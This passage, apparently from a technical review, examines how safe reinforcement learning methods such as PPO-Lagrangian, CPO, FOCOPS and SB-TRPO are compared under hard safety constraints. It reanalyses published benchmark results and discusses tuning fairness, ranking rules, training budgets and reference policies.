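| Entropy coefficient 0 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 9.8 | 53.5 |
| Entropy coefficient 0.02 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 74.5 | 29.3 |

FOCOPS leads the three PPO-based methods by a wide margin at the base settings but falls far behind them with a lower clip. The clip is not a safety setting, yet lowering it more than tripled PPO-Lagrangian's reward. Changing the safety-specific settings of the PPO-based methods altered their rewards by a factor of about 2.5 at most.

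Giving every method the same settings does not make the comparison fair. With an entropy coefficient of 0, FOCOPS earns more than five times as much reward as any other method, and with 0.02 it comes last. The base settings came from Brax, an older simulation library, and suited walking robots without constraints. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered one of the settings specific to FOCOPS in a longer experiment, its reward on Point Push rose from 52.8 to 71.2, which made up much of its shortfall.

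A fairer procedure gives each method the same number of tuning trials and the same rule for choosing its settings. Under a hard constraint, the rule might be to choose the setting with the highest return among those that reach a required safety probability. The chosen setting then needs new training runs, because the best score from many trials is partly due to luck. If 20 settings are equally good and their measured scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of them will look about 9 points better than it is, on average.

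Wagner and colleagues tuned less evenly. They searched values of SB-TRPO's safety setting between 0.6 and 0.9 and used 0.75 for every task, but left the competing methods at a software library's default settings, apart from the cost limit. They had a reason to search, since their setting was new and had no default. Using one value for all tasks also limits how much they could gain from the search. But nobody knows how well the competitors would have done with a similar search at a cost limit of zero.

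### How the ranking rule chooses the winner

The main CRAX comparison used the base settings, with ten seeds for each of 24 combinations of task and difficulty level. A method wins a combination if it has the highest reward among the methods with an average cost below 25. The last two columns below show results recalculated from the published averages, accepting any cost up to 25.5.

| Method | Wins | Within limit | Wins at 25.5 | Within 25.5 |
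|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 8 | 75% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 5 | 92% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 5 | 75% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% | 1 | 100% |
| PPO | 2 | 12% | 2 | 12% |
| PPOPID | 1 | 79% | 1 | 88% |
| PPOCost | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| PPOSauté | 1 | 25% | 1 | 25% |

Tomilin and colleagues conclude that no method dominates, and this holds under either limit. P3O wins most often, and PPO-Lagrangian is the most reliable at meeting the limit. The rankings below P3O are less certain. On the easiest level of Point Goal, for example, FOCOPS had the highest reward, but its average cost was 25.1, so the win went to PPO-Lagrangian. CRPO lost a win on Reacher Reach because its cost was 25.0.

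Counting wins also ignores their size. P3O won the hardest level of Spider Lift with a reward of 0.1, while its rivals scored 0.0 and no method had learned to walk. That win counts as much as FOCOPS's on Point Push, where it scored 64.3 and the next method within the cost limit scored 26.6. PPO, which ignores cost, won two tasks where its cost happened to stay below 25.

PPOSauté, which adds the remaining cost allowance to the agent's observations, performed best only on Reacher Reach, with an average reward of 176.6. In the tuning experiments, three seeds with the same listed settings averaged 24.8. The gap could come from chance or from an unlisted difference between the two sets of runs, and either would make the Reacher Reach result doubtful.

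When methods are ranked by the share of combinations within the limit, a robot that barely moves does well. PPO-Lagrangian and P3O both met the limit on the hardest level of Point Goal, but their rewards were 7.0 and 56.0, respectively. A benchmark should publish the reward and cost for every task so that readers can rank methods by a different rule.

### What a cost limit of zero does to a Lagrangian method

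As noted earlier, the price of cost in a Lagrangian method, λ, can only rise when the cost limit is zero. The update that Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, give for methods of this kind amounts to

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_c-d)\big),$$

where Ĵ_c is the estimated cost of the current policy, d is the cost limit and η is a learning rate. With d = 25 and η = 0.01, a cost of 40 raises the price by 0.15 and a cost of 10 lowers it by 0.15. With d = 0, a cost of 40 raises it by 0.4, a cost of 10 still raises it by 0.1, and a cost of 0 leaves it unchanged. The price can fall only if a neural network estimates the cost and wrongly predicts a negative number.

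At a limit of zero, the final Lagrange multiplier is therefore its starting value plus the learning rate η times the sum of all the costs measured during training. With η = 0.01, if the first 100 measurements average 50, they add 50 to the multiplier, and that increase remains however safe the policy later becomes. If the benchmark ends each episode at its first violation and gives that violation a cost of 1, the first 100 measurements can add at most 1. A learning rate that worked without termination may then be far too low, so a designer who adds termination should tune it again.

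A multiplier that never falls can be a reasonable choice, and Liu and colleagues deliberately added one to their method. During training, the method looks for a nearby action with a lower predicted cost and pulls the policy towards it. The added multiplier controls the strength of the pull. It rises whenever the method finds such an action and otherwise stays the same, so the pull returns at full strength if the policy becomes unsafe again. The pull disappears when no nearby action is better, whereas a high multiplier on cost keeps discouraging any action with even a small estimated risk.

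Liu and colleagues tested cost limits of 25, 15 and 5, but not zero. Their results show that a stricter limit does not reliably produce a safer policy. On a hopping robot with a speed limit, a Lagrangian version of TD3 had an average cost of 7 with a cost limit of 15, but 390 with a cost limit of 5.

### How CPO gets stuck

CPO has no penalty weight that can overshoot, but Wagner and colleagues give a two-state example in which it gets stuck when the cost limit is zero. In a robot version of the example, the robot first chooses whether to enter a workshop, and entering earns 1 point. Inside, it works either carefully, at no cost, or carelessly, at a cost of 1. The best policy is to always enter and work carefully.

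Suppose the robot starts by entering half the time and working carelessly half the time it is inside. Its expected cost is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is above zero, so CPO ignores reward and takes the step that lowers the cost most. That step can make the robot more careful or make it enter less often, but never makes it enter more often. Because each CPO update is small, the probability of careless work shrinks but never reaches zero, so the expected cost stays above zero and CPO never returns to improving reward. The robot therefore never enters more than half the time, and its average return never exceeds 0.5, although a return of 1 is possible at zero cost.

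With a limit of 0.05, CPO could start raising the reward again once the robot entered 20% of the time and was careless in 20% of those visits, because the expected cost would then be 0.04. However, this limit would not push CPO to reduce careless work below 5%. SB-TRPO can also raise the reward again, because it requires only part of the largest possible cost reduction, which leaves room to make the robot enter more often as it becomes more careful.

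The example assumes that CPO uses the exact cost. In practice, CPO estimates the cost from a batch of episodes. At a true cost of 0.001, a batch of 20 episodes contains no violation 98% of the time, and CPO would then treat the policy as safe and resume improving reward. Even so, the trap seems to matter in real training. Wagner and colleagues compared the direction of CPO's updates with the direction that increases reward fastest. On a task where a car drives in circles, the angle between them was mostly around 90 degrees or more, so the typical update left reward about the same or reduced it.

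### The test with a limit of 15

Wagner and colleagues also trained four of the competing methods with a cost limit of 15 and scored them by the same strict standard. Each cell gives the safe reward, then the share of episodes without a violation. RCPO is another Lagrangian method.

| Method | Car Circle, limit 0 | Car Circle, limit 15 | Point Goal, limit 0 | Point Goal, limit 15 | Swimmer, limit 0 | Swimmer, limit 15 |
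|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.96, 99% | 8.3, 54% | −1.3, 86% | 0.29, 69% | −3.8, 99% | 0.0, 0.1% |
| C-TRPO | 0.54, 97% | 11, 69% | −2.2, 88% | 1.2, 66% | −18, 97% | 0.05, 0.9% |
| RCPO | 10, 90% | 9.4, 61% | −0.01, 85% | 1.0, 71% | 7.0, 67% | 0.0, 0% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 11, 81% | 6.8, 44% | 0.09, 79% | −0.18, 82% | 1.3, 33% | 0.0, 0% |

They conclude that on the easier tasks the looser limit makes the methods much less safe without substantially improving reward. On Car Circle, that is true of the two Lagrangian methods but not of C-TRPO, whose safe reward rose twentyfold. The zero limit had evidently stopped C-TRPO from learning the task.

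The same limit of 15 affects each task differently. The swimming robot can exceed its speed limit for 15 steps in every episode and still comply, which explains why almost none of its episodes are clean. In Point Goal, costs come in bursts, so many episodes can be clean even when the average cost is 15. The limit of 15 was also hardly a relaxation there, because the four methods still had average costs between 9 and 17 with a limit of zero.

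Wagner and colleagues write that learning seems to require an average cost of about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks and about 10 on Point Push, but well below 1 on the circle and speed tasks. A limit of 15 was therefore far too loose for Car Circle and the swimmer, and a limit of 0.5 would have better tested whether a small allowance in training helps.

### Should methods built for soft constraints train at zero?

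The argument for training every method with a constraint limit of zero is that the task allows no violations. A limit of zero also needs no tuning, and every method then solves the same problem. A positive limit has to change from task to task, and once a method meets it, the constraint does not require the method to become any safer.

The argument against setting the cost limit to zero is that a poor score may reflect the setting rather than the method. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* why a limit near zero on an episode's total cost tends to fail. An episode may have thousands of steps, so the policy easily breaks the limit, and the total doesn't show which actions caused the cost. The agent often stops improving or ends up with a positive cost anyway.

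Their own comparison used a different standard in training than for judging the finished policy. They wanted policies with zero cost, but in training they limited the expected discounted future cost at each state to 0.1. With costs of 0 or 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a violation that is sure to happen within 229 steps exceeds that limit. They used the same limit on six tasks.

A hard-constraint benchmark can allow the training limit to be tuned separately for each method, then judge every finished policy by whether it commits a violation. If the benchmark also publishes each method's result with a training limit of zero, readers can see how much the method depends on the choice of limit.

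### When one method knows more than another

PS2-RL, the method of Yun and colleagues, was safe in every test episode, while CPO often failed. But the methods had very different information. CPO learns only from rewards and costs, while PS2-RL needs an exact model of how the vehicle moves, and a small safe region with a controller that provably keeps the vehicle inside it. Before each action, PS2-RL uses the model to predict where a backup policy would take the vehicle. It then changes the proposed action only as much as needed for the backup policy to be able to return the vehicle to the safe region without a violation.

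In experiments with the quadrotor, when Yun and colleagues removed the correction after training, the share of safe episodes fell to 0%. When they added the correction only after training, every episode was safe, but tracking was 41–45% worse than when they also trained with it. So the safety comes from the model and the correction, and much of the performance comes from training with the correction in place. Comparing PS2-RL's safety with CPO's therefore mainly measures the value of the model.

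A better test of the effect of learning compares versions with the same knowledge. Yun and colleagues replaced their learned backup policy with a hand-designed one. Both versions were always safe, but the quadrotor's average position error was 1.34 metres with the hand-designed backup and 0.59 metres with the learned one. The two versions were otherwise the same, so the difference can be credited to the learned backup.

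Yun and colleagues divide their results tables into penalty methods, constrained methods and provably safe methods. A benchmark with more varied methods could group them by what each one receives.

| What the method receives | Example | Fair comparison within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and costs only | PPO-Lagrangian, CPO, SB-TRPO | Safety and return |
| A safe policy to start from | A method that improves a cautious controller | Improvement over that policy |
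| An approximate model | A shield that looks a few steps ahead | Safety and return with the same model, including when the model is slightly wrong |
| An exact model and a certified fallback | PS2-RL | Return, computing time and the range of starting states the proof covers |

The groups can still appear in one table, since an engineer who has a good model will want to know how much using it improves the results. It may improve safety less than expected. On the lane-keeping task, a method with no model and a large penalty for violations was also safe in every episode, although its sideways error was about twice that of PS2-RL.

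Observations also give a method information, so a benchmark should only rank entries against each other if they use the same observations. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues found that every method they trained with images from the robot's own camera earned less reward than it did with direct sensor readings.

### Steps, episodes and computing time

When violations end episodes, training every agent for the same number of episodes gives safer agents more data. For example, an agent that always reaches the time limit of 1,000 steps collects ten times as much data as one that survives for 100 steps on average.

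| Budget | Short-lived agent | Long-lived agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 episodes | 1 million steps | 10 million steps |
| 10 million steps | 100,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes |

If every method gets the same number of episodes, an early advantage grows, because an agent that becomes safer gets longer episodes and so more experience to learn from. A budget in steps avoids this and is the better choice in simulation. On a real robot, resets also take time. If the robot acts 20 times per second and each reset takes 30 seconds, 10 million steps would take about 41 days for an agent whose episodes last 100 steps and 9 days for one whose episodes last 1,000. A budget in hours would then be fairer than one in steps.

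The budget should include every step a method needs. When Tomilin and colleagues trained some agents first on easier levels or without a constraint, they counted those steps toward the same total. If a method trains a separate backup policy, those training steps should count too.

Giving every method the same number of training steps may still favour methods that learn quickly over methods that end up better. Liu and colleagues trained CPO and another method, CUP, for the same one to three million steps as their own methods, which reuse old experience. CPO and CUP were still improving on several tasks when training stopped. The comparison is fair for someone who can run only that many steps, but it does not show which method would score higher with more. Publishing scores at two training lengths, such as 3 million and 30 million steps, would cover both cases.

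Methods also use very different amounts of computation per step. In CRAX, a run took 13 minutes with PPO and 41 minutes with SAC, which reuses each recorded step 16 times on average. At the speeds Wagner and colleagues measured, the policy updates for 20 million steps would take about 4 minutes with SB-TRPO and 19 hours with PPO-Lagrangian, not counting the simulation. A benchmark should therefore report computing time as well as the number of steps.

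### Reference policies

A score means little without the scores of simple policies to compare it with. The following example uses the hard version of PointGoal1. The trained policy is from the earlier example, and the other figures are plausible assumptions.

| Policy | Clean episodes | Average return with termination | Average return without termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motionless robot | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
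| Random actions | 700 of 1,000 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Unconstrained PPO | 8 of 1,000 | 5.6 | 27 |
| Scripted driver with a full map | 1,000 of 1,000 | 24 | 24 |
| Human | 20 of 20 | 22 | 22 |
| Trained policy | 905 of 1,000 | 19 | 20 |

The unconstrained policy shows how much reward is available to an agent that ignores safety, but only if its episodes continue after a violation. With termination, it earns less than the trained policy because it soon enters a hazard. Its reward is also not a reliable upper limit. On the middle level of CRAX's Point Goal, unconstrained PPO earned 30.0, while FOCOPS earned 73.3 and met the cost limit. Removing a constraint can't lower the best achievable reward, so PPO must have been far from the best possible policy.

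The inactive policy shows what score a robot can get by staying safe without attempting the task. In Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, a robot loses points when it moves away from its goal, so a trained policy can score below zero. CPO averaged −1.5 in Point Goal with 86% clean episodes. A robot that stood still, clear of the hazards, would have done better on both measures. For a flying or walking robot, the inactive policy has to hover or stand, since switching off the motors would cause a fall.

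A random policy shows how often violations happen without learning, but that rate depends on how the policy chooses its actions, so the benchmark has to specify the method. A robot that moves 1 cm in a new random direction at each step typically ends up about 32 cm from its start after 1,000 steps. If it keeps each direction for 50 steps, it typically ends up about 2.2 metres away and encounters many more hazards.

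A human player can show that a task allows both safety and a good return. The player should see what the agent sees, act at the same rate and know that a single violation ends the episode. The benchmark should also report how long the player practised. Few people will play 1,000 episodes, and 20 episodes without a violation show only that the player's violation rate is probably below 14%. The human result is therefore a better guide to the return a careful player can reach than to the level of safety an agent should match.

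## Reading published results under hard constraints

Few published comparisons include a motionless robot or a scripted driver as a baseline, so readers have to judge the scores using the paper's other numbers. Two comparisons from 2025 show how much readers can learn from those numbers. One used the HASARD games, with immediate consequences for a violation. The other used Safety-Gymnasium, where episodes continued after a violation and the researchers counted violations afterwards.

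### HASARD's hard setting

Tomilin and colleagues trained three methods under hard constraints on the easiest level of each game. They used five seeds per method and averaged the last ten data points of training. The table shows average reward, with average cost in brackets, and includes PPO's results in the soft version.

| Game | PPO, soft | PPO, hard | PPOCost, hard | PPO-Lagrangian, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
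| Armament Burden | 9.68 (109) | 13.97 (0.70) | 5.19 (0.03) | 0.01 (0.00) |
| Volcanic Venture | 51.64 (173) | 15.47 (1,410) | 0.65 (15.83) | 1.15 (12.49) |
| Remedy Rush | 50.78 (52) | 18.09 (8.28) | 0.01 (0.21) | 0.01 (0.19) |
| Collateral Damage | 78.61 (41) | 10.12 (9.40) | 0.47 (0.55) | 0.15 (0.54) |
| Precipice Plunge | 243.42 (476) | 38.40 (10.00) | 37.00 (10.00) | 194.4 (0.65) |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 29.67 (14) | 3.73 (12.52) | 0.67 (0.87) | 0.03 (0.13) |

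PPO lost between 64% and 87% of its soft-constraint reward in every game except Armament Burden. PPO-Lagrangian earned almost nothing in five games but did far better than the other algorithms in Precipice Plunge.

Tomilin and colleagues attribute the near-zero rewards to the safe exploration problem. They say the penalty for exploring is so high that PPOCost and PPO-Lagrangian become too cautious to learn the task. The paper states a penalty of 10 only for Armament Burden, but the costs suggest the same penalty in Precipice Plunge, Remedy Rush and Collateral Damage. If so, PPO violated the constraint in every episode of Precipice Plunge, 94% of episodes of Collateral Damage and 83% of episodes of Remedy Rush.

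### Testing the explanation

Remedy Rush shows how heavily exploration can be penalized. The easiest level starts with 30 health vials, worth 1 point each, and 40 harmful items. Ignoring the higher-value health items, an agent that picks up items at random collects an average of 0.75 vials before its first harmful item. If that item carries a penalty of 10 and ends the episode, PPOCost's agent scores an average of −9.25 by picking up items at random, compared with 0 for standing still. In the soft version, the penalty is 1, so each random pickup loses only 0.14 points on average.

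Standing still might also be the best policy under that penalty. PPOCost would then have solved its problem correctly, and the penalty would be at fault. To check, a reader can score each method's final policy by PPOCost's objective. That objective is reward minus cost if the penalty weight was 1, as in the main experiments.

| Game | PPOCost's policy | Best policy from another method |
|---|---|---|
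| Armament Burden | 5.2 | 13.3 (PPO) |
| Volcanic Venture | −15.2 | −11.3 (PPO-Lagrangian) |
| Remedy Rush | −0.2 | 9.8 (PPO) |
| Collateral Damage | −0.1 | 0.7 (PPO) |
| Precipice Plunge | 27.0 | 193.8 (PPO-Lagrangian) |
| Detonator's Dilemma | −0.2 | −0.1 (PPO-Lagrangian) |

In Remedy Rush, PPO's policy beats standing still by almost ten points on this measure, even though PPO does not account for cost. PPOCost therefore missed a much better policy, which supports the paper's explanation. In Volcanic Venture and Detonator's Dilemma, no method found a policy that beats the score of 0 for standing still, so standing still may be the right response to the penalty in those games.

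In Armament Burden, PPOCost scored 5.19 with a fixed weight on cost, while PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.01 under the same rules. Early violations may have left PPO-Lagrangian's weight on cost stuck too high, which can happen when the cost limit is zero. Reluctance to explore does not explain the gap by itself.

An agent can also become inactive without any hard rule. In the soft version of Remedy Rush, Tomilin and colleagues raised PPOCost's penalty weight from 1 to 2, and its reward fell from 18.3 to zero. The larger penalty was enough to cause this collapse, so we can't tell from the hard-constraint results how much termination added.

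Evidence from another field supports the exploration account. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) reports each training run separately. In the two scenarios where learning was hardest, unconstrained PPO reached its final reward only after a period of frequent violations, while most runs of the methods that limit expected cost moved towards the reward for standing down. In one of those scenarios, two PPO-Lagrangian runs escaped this outcome, but no CPO or FOCOPS runs did. Averaging over seeds would have hidden the difference between the PPO-Lagrangian runs and made the method look moderately active.

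If exploration is the obstacle, starting with an easier task should help. Tomilin and colleagues tested this with PPOPID under soft constraints. Training on the three levels of Remedy Rush from easiest to hardest gave a reward of 18.8 on the hardest level, compared with 6.7 for the same number of steps on that level alone. They suggest similarly lowering the cost limit gradually to zero for hard constraints, but leave this to future work.

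### Why PPOCost jumped

PPOCost fell in every episode of the hard version of Precipice Plunge, but it learned an almost perfect descent in the soft version, with a reward of 237.7 and a cost of 0.69.

PPOCost's smaller penalty for a fall in the hard version probably explains much of this reversal. The game gives 0.05 points per unit of depth, so PPO's soft reward of 243 corresponds to a descent of 4,868 units. A fall does 0.1 health points of damage for each unit beyond the first 96, so a single fall of that depth has a cost of 477. PPO's average cost was 476, which fits an agent that jumps straight to the bottom. In the soft version, that jump would therefore give PPOCost a net loss of about 234 points. In the hard version, a fall appears to have a cost of only 10, so a jump that earns 37 points still gives a net gain of 27.

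Walking down would still have earned more in total, but the agents discounted future reward with γ = 0.99. An episode has 525 decisions because each action lasts four of its 2,100 time steps. If PPO-Lagrangian's 194 points arrived evenly over the whole episode, their discounted value at the start would be about 37. PPO's 38 points from a jump that lasted ten decisions would also be worth about 37. A faster descent would make walking worth more than jumping, so the descent time is needed to tell whether PPO failed to explore or optimised a short-sighted objective.

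PPO-Lagrangian's success fits this account. Its penalty on cost can rise until it outweighs the reward from jumping, and the safe alternative, the staircase, earns reward immediately. Each 24-unit step earns 1.2 points with no risk of damage. An agent in Remedy Rush has no such series of safe, rewarded steps. PPO-Lagrangian even earned more under the hard rule than under the soft one, where it scored 147 with a cost of 45.

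### What happened to the reward after a fall

Tomilin and colleagues write that termination withholds all rewards, but PPO fell in every episode of Precipice Plunge and still averaged 38.40, which they describe as a small reward for the initial leap. The figures for Remedy Rush also suggest that failed episodes kept their reward. Only 17% of episodes were clean, and if only those counted, they would have to average 105 points to produce the published 18.09. An average of 105 would be about twice PPO's reward under the soft constraint. "Withheld" probably refers to future reward, but the agent may instead have lost its reward in training while the logged figures still included it. PPO's safe reward in Precipice Plunge is zero either way, but the agent would have learned from different rewards in each case.

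The size of PPO's reward is also odd. A reward of 38.40 corresponds to a descent of 768 units, less than a sixth of the way down. An agent that jumped straight to the bottom, as PPO did in the soft version, would collect nearly all of its 243 points before landing. Perhaps the agent hit a ledge, the episode ended in mid-air, or the environment did withhold part of the reward. A recording of one episode would show which of these happened.

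### An agent that never falls

PPO-Lagrangian's average cost of 0.65 does not fit Tomilin and colleagues' report that it reached the bottom of the cave without ever falling. Each fall incurs a cost of 10, so the agent fell in 6.5% of episodes.

The falls may have come from all five seeds, or one seed may have fallen in a third of its episodes while the other four never fell. In the second case, the description would be accurate for a typical policy but not for the method. Some falls may also have come from random actions, because the agents were still exploring during those last data points. Those actions would not occur in a separate test with exploration turned off.

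The average return is just as hard to interpret. Four seeds at 243 and one at zero would average 194.4, the published figure, but so would five seeds that each got 80% of the way down. In the first case, a researcher could train several policies and keep a good one, whereas in the second no policy completes the task.

### More reward under stricter rules

PPO earned 44% more in the hard version of Armament Burden than in the soft one, although Tomilin and colleagues call the two returns similar. Their explanation is that PPO learned to avoid heavy weapons.

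That could raise the reward above its soft level because overloading is a poor strategy in both versions, and dropping every weapon is a much clearer signal of this than a gradual loss of speed. If PPO was overloaded throughout an episode of the soft game, its cost of 109 would mean that it carried about 50% more than its capacity and moved at about half its normal speed.

The paper gives two lists of weapon weights, and the explanation fits one much better than the other. In one list, every weapon's weight equals its reward, so a full load is worth about the same whatever it contains. In the other, a pistol weighs 0.05 and is worth 0.1 points, while the heaviest weapon weighs 6 and is worth 1 point, so pistols are worth twelve times as much per unit of weight as the heaviest weapon.

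The agent may have collected the same reward repeatedly, but far too rarely to explain the gain. Under the published formula, the agent receives the reward for weapons when it picks them up, although the description says this happens on delivery. If the formula is right, an agent that loses its weapons could get more reward by collecting more. But a cost of 0.70, at 10 per breach, means only seven breaches in 100 episodes.

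Results from the soft version could show whether less overloading brings more reward, but some of them need correcting first. In a test of different cost weights, PPOCost's reported reward in Armament Burden was 16.40 at a weight of 0.1, compared with 9.68 for PPO. In the same test, its reported reward in Precipice Plunge was 610, although reaching the bottom is worth about 243. These figures make sense if the researchers subtracted a tenth of the cost during training but added back all of it when they reported the reward. Removing the excess gives 242 in Precipice Plunge and 8.2 in Armament Burden, so the apparent improvement over PPO disappears.

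Level 2 provides better evidence, because PPOCost's weight there was 1, so the error would not arise. PPOCost, which avoided overloading, earned a reward of 7.59 with a cost of 6, while PPO earned 4.24 with a cost of 100. PPO's soft score was therefore not the upper bound that Tomilin and colleagues take it to be.

### No spread across seeds

Chance could also explain the gain in Armament Burden, because the table of hard results does not show the variation between seeds. With five seeds per version, a difference of 4.3 points is significant at the 5% level only if the standard deviation between seeds is below about 2.9 points.

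Results in this game probably vary widely. Tomilin and colleagues report two results for PPOCost in soft Armament Burden at the same weight of 1. The policy worked in the main results, with a reward of 5.47, but was inactive in the test of different weights, with a reward of 0.13. Under the hard rule, PPOCost's reward was 5.19 and PPO-Lagrangian's was 0.01. This gap is about as large, so a single average for each method is weak evidence that PPOCost handles the rule better.

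Even ten seeds can leave wide uncertainty about safety. In the lane-keeping experiment by Yun and colleagues, CPO had an interquartile mean safety of 73.7% across ten seeds, with a 95% interval from 32.5% to 99.6%. In Precipice Plunge, the gap between PPO-Lagrangian's 194.4 and PPO's 38.40 is probably too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

### SB-TRPO's comparison at a limit of zero

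Wagner and colleagues compared eleven methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds per method and a cost limit of zero for the ten competitors. They calculated safety probability and safe reward from the last 50 training episodes.

The following results are for Point Goal at its hardest level. The last two columns come from dividing the published averages by the fractions of clean and failed episodes.

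| Method | Average return | Safe reward | Safety probability | Return per clean episode | Cost per failed episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 7.2 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 6.3 | 129 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 2.2 | 0.34 | 6.5 | 133 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 1.3 | 0.47 | 2.8 | 79 |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.68 | 2.4 | 56 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 81 |
| RCPO | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.85 | −0.01 | 80 |
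| CPO | −1.5 | −1.3 | 0.86 | −1.5 | 66 |

CUP, which adjusts each update to fit an estimate of the constraint, has the highest average return but ranks fourth on safe reward. It earns nearly as much in an episode without a violation as in a failed one, so the drop comes almost entirely from failing in 85% of episodes. FOCOPS earns about the same per clean episode but completes more than twice as many of them, which gives it the highest safe reward. CPO is much safer than either but scores lower overall.

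When SB-TRPO fails, its cost is less than half that of CUP or FOCOPS, so it fails less often and less badly.

### Which method won

The answer depends on the required safety probability.

| Required safety probability | Best method | Its safe reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | SB-TRPO | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | RCPO | −0.01 |
| 0.9 | None | – |

At a required safety level of 0.8, no trained policy beats standing still. SB-TRPO offers the best compromise at a lenient level, but none of the eleven methods solves Point Goal as a hard-constraint task. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that safety is far from perfect on the harder tasks and recommend additional safeguards in deployment.

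They also claim that SB-TRPO always leads on at least one of two measures: safe reward among methods with a safety probability of at least 0.5, and safety probability among methods with a positive safe reward. This rule gives a method two chances to lead on each task, and a tie counts as leading. On the hopping robot, SB-TRPO has a safe reward of 860, below CPO's 880 and FOCOPS's 970, so it leads only by tying with them at a rounded safety probability of 1.0.

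In Point Goal, the published results are strong evidence that SB-TRPO is safer than FOCOPS, but weak evidence that FOCOPS earns more safe reward. SB-TRPO has a safety probability of 0.68 ± 0.07 and a safe reward of 1.6 ± 0.5, compared with 0.34 ± 0.05 and 2.2 ± 1.2 for FOCOPS. If these spreads are standard deviations across five seeds, the safety probabilities differ by about nine standard errors and the safe rewards by about one, so the order of the safe rewards could easily change in a repeat.

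These calculations are approximate because the spreads seem to include fluctuations during training as well as differences between seeds. SB-TRPO's average cost on the hopping robot is 0.00028 ± 0.00208. The standard deviation of five non-negative numbers can't be more than √5, or about 2.2, times their average, but this one is more than seven times the average. It must cover at least 55 numbers, presumably from several points late in each training run. A reader therefore can't tell whether one policy in five was unsafe.

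Exploration noise may account for some of the violations. If violations occur at a constant rate in 1,000-step episodes, a safety probability of 0.68 corresponds to about one violation every 2,600 steps, which exploration noise could plausibly cause. Wagner and colleagues instead point to sparse cost signals and noisy estimates of how to improve the policy. Testing the trained policies with exploration switched off would distinguish between these explanations.

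### What each design can reveal

Wagner and colleagues watched recordings of the trained policies and saw the same kind of caution as in HASARD. When the task was to drive in circles, CPO moved back and forth near the centre. In Car Goal, a version of Point Goal with a wheeled car, it avoided the area with the goals and hazards. No episode ended at a violation, so overcaution can occur without termination. HASARD's results are consistent with termination making overcaution worse but do not prove it, because the hard version also changed the cost limit and the size of the cost.

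PPO is a cleaner test of the consequence because it uses neither the cost nor the limit. In the soft version of Collateral Damage, it killed 1.9 enemies for every bystander. Assuming a violation ends the episode in the hard version, as it does in Volcanic Venture, PPO killed at least 10 enemies per violation there. In Remedy Rush, its reward per violation rose from about 1 point in the soft version to at least 18 in the hard version. PPO learned to be far more careful because violations lost it future reward. Tomilin and colleagues discuss this effect only for Armament Burden, and the lower average rewards obscure it in the other games.

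The Safety-Gymnasium comparison cannot measure that effect because its environments impose no consequence for violations. It also includes no method that ignores cost, so it doesn't show how much reward the methods gave up for safety. Its strength is that all the methods ran in the same environment, and anyone with each episode's return and cost can rescore the results. HASARD's averages can't be rescored this way because many different mixtures of clean and failed episodes could produce the same average.

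| Question | HASARD's hard setting | SB-TRPO's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Does the consequence change what agents learn? | Yes, as PPO's results show | Cannot tell |
| How many episodes are clean? | Only by assuming the cost of a violation | Reported directly |
| How bad are the failures? | Hidden where the episode ends | Average cost shows it |
| How much reward is available without safety? | PPO gives an estimate | No unconstrained method |
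| Do seeds differ? | Not reported | Partly, but mixed with late changes in training |

Other papers from 2026 use rules between these two designs. In *LOCU* (2026), simulated walking robots must stay upright and above a minimum height. When a robot falls, the simulator freezes its state and reward until the time limit, so that early endings do not distort the measured constraints. All episodes then have the same length, but an early fall has a large effect on cost. If the frozen robot is tilted beyond the permitted angle, a fall at step 100 of 1,000 adds 900 unsafe steps, while a fall at step 900 adds 100. The robot also keeps receiving the reward it had at the moment it fell, so a high return does not prove that it kept walking.

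During training, the method of Milosevic and colleagues reduces reward after a violation but keeps the simulator running, so researchers can still observe what the robot does next.

*SafeExplorer* ends an episode when a robot falls, and compares its method with PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. Each fall has a cost of 1, so the cost limit of 0.05 is a chance constraint that allows falls in up to one episode in 20. With a multiplier learning rate of 0.035, the ordinary update raises PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier by 0.033 when every episode fails and lowers it by 0.00175 when none does. Because the multiplier decreases 19 times more slowly than it increases in these two cases, early failures could leave the agent too cautious for a long time, much as they would with a limit of zero. The baselines shared a common set of settings and were not tuned individually, so a poor result for PPO-Lagrangian could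 reflect this imbalance.

Like caution, recklessness can persist through training. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) tests robots that have to reach goals and receive only a one-bit signal when they fail. It reports time at the goal and survival time separately, over five seeds. Humanoid robots trained with an existing method, Scaling-CRL, survived only briefly throughout training and were slow to improve at reaching goals. According to the paper, this happened because the method kept reinforcing behaviour that led close to failure. The paper's own method, Safe-CRL, improved both measures. Because the two are reported separately, readers can see that the robots didn't gain survival time by giving up on the goal.

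Near-zero cost is achievable on some tasks. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a method called JointSAC with a cost limit of zero on Safety-Gymnasium's speed-limit tasks, then ran 300 test episodes for each of five seeds. Its highest average cost in any of 11 environments was 0.03, on the hopping robot. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, at most 3% of those episodes contained a violation. Return should be checked as well as cost, because an agent trained with PCPO, one of the competing methods, walked backwards on the Ant task. These results do not overturn the poor safety scores in Point Goal, because speed limits are an easier test than navigation among hazards. CPO and FOCOPS also reached a safety probability of 1.0 on the hopping robot in the comparison by Wagner and colleagues.

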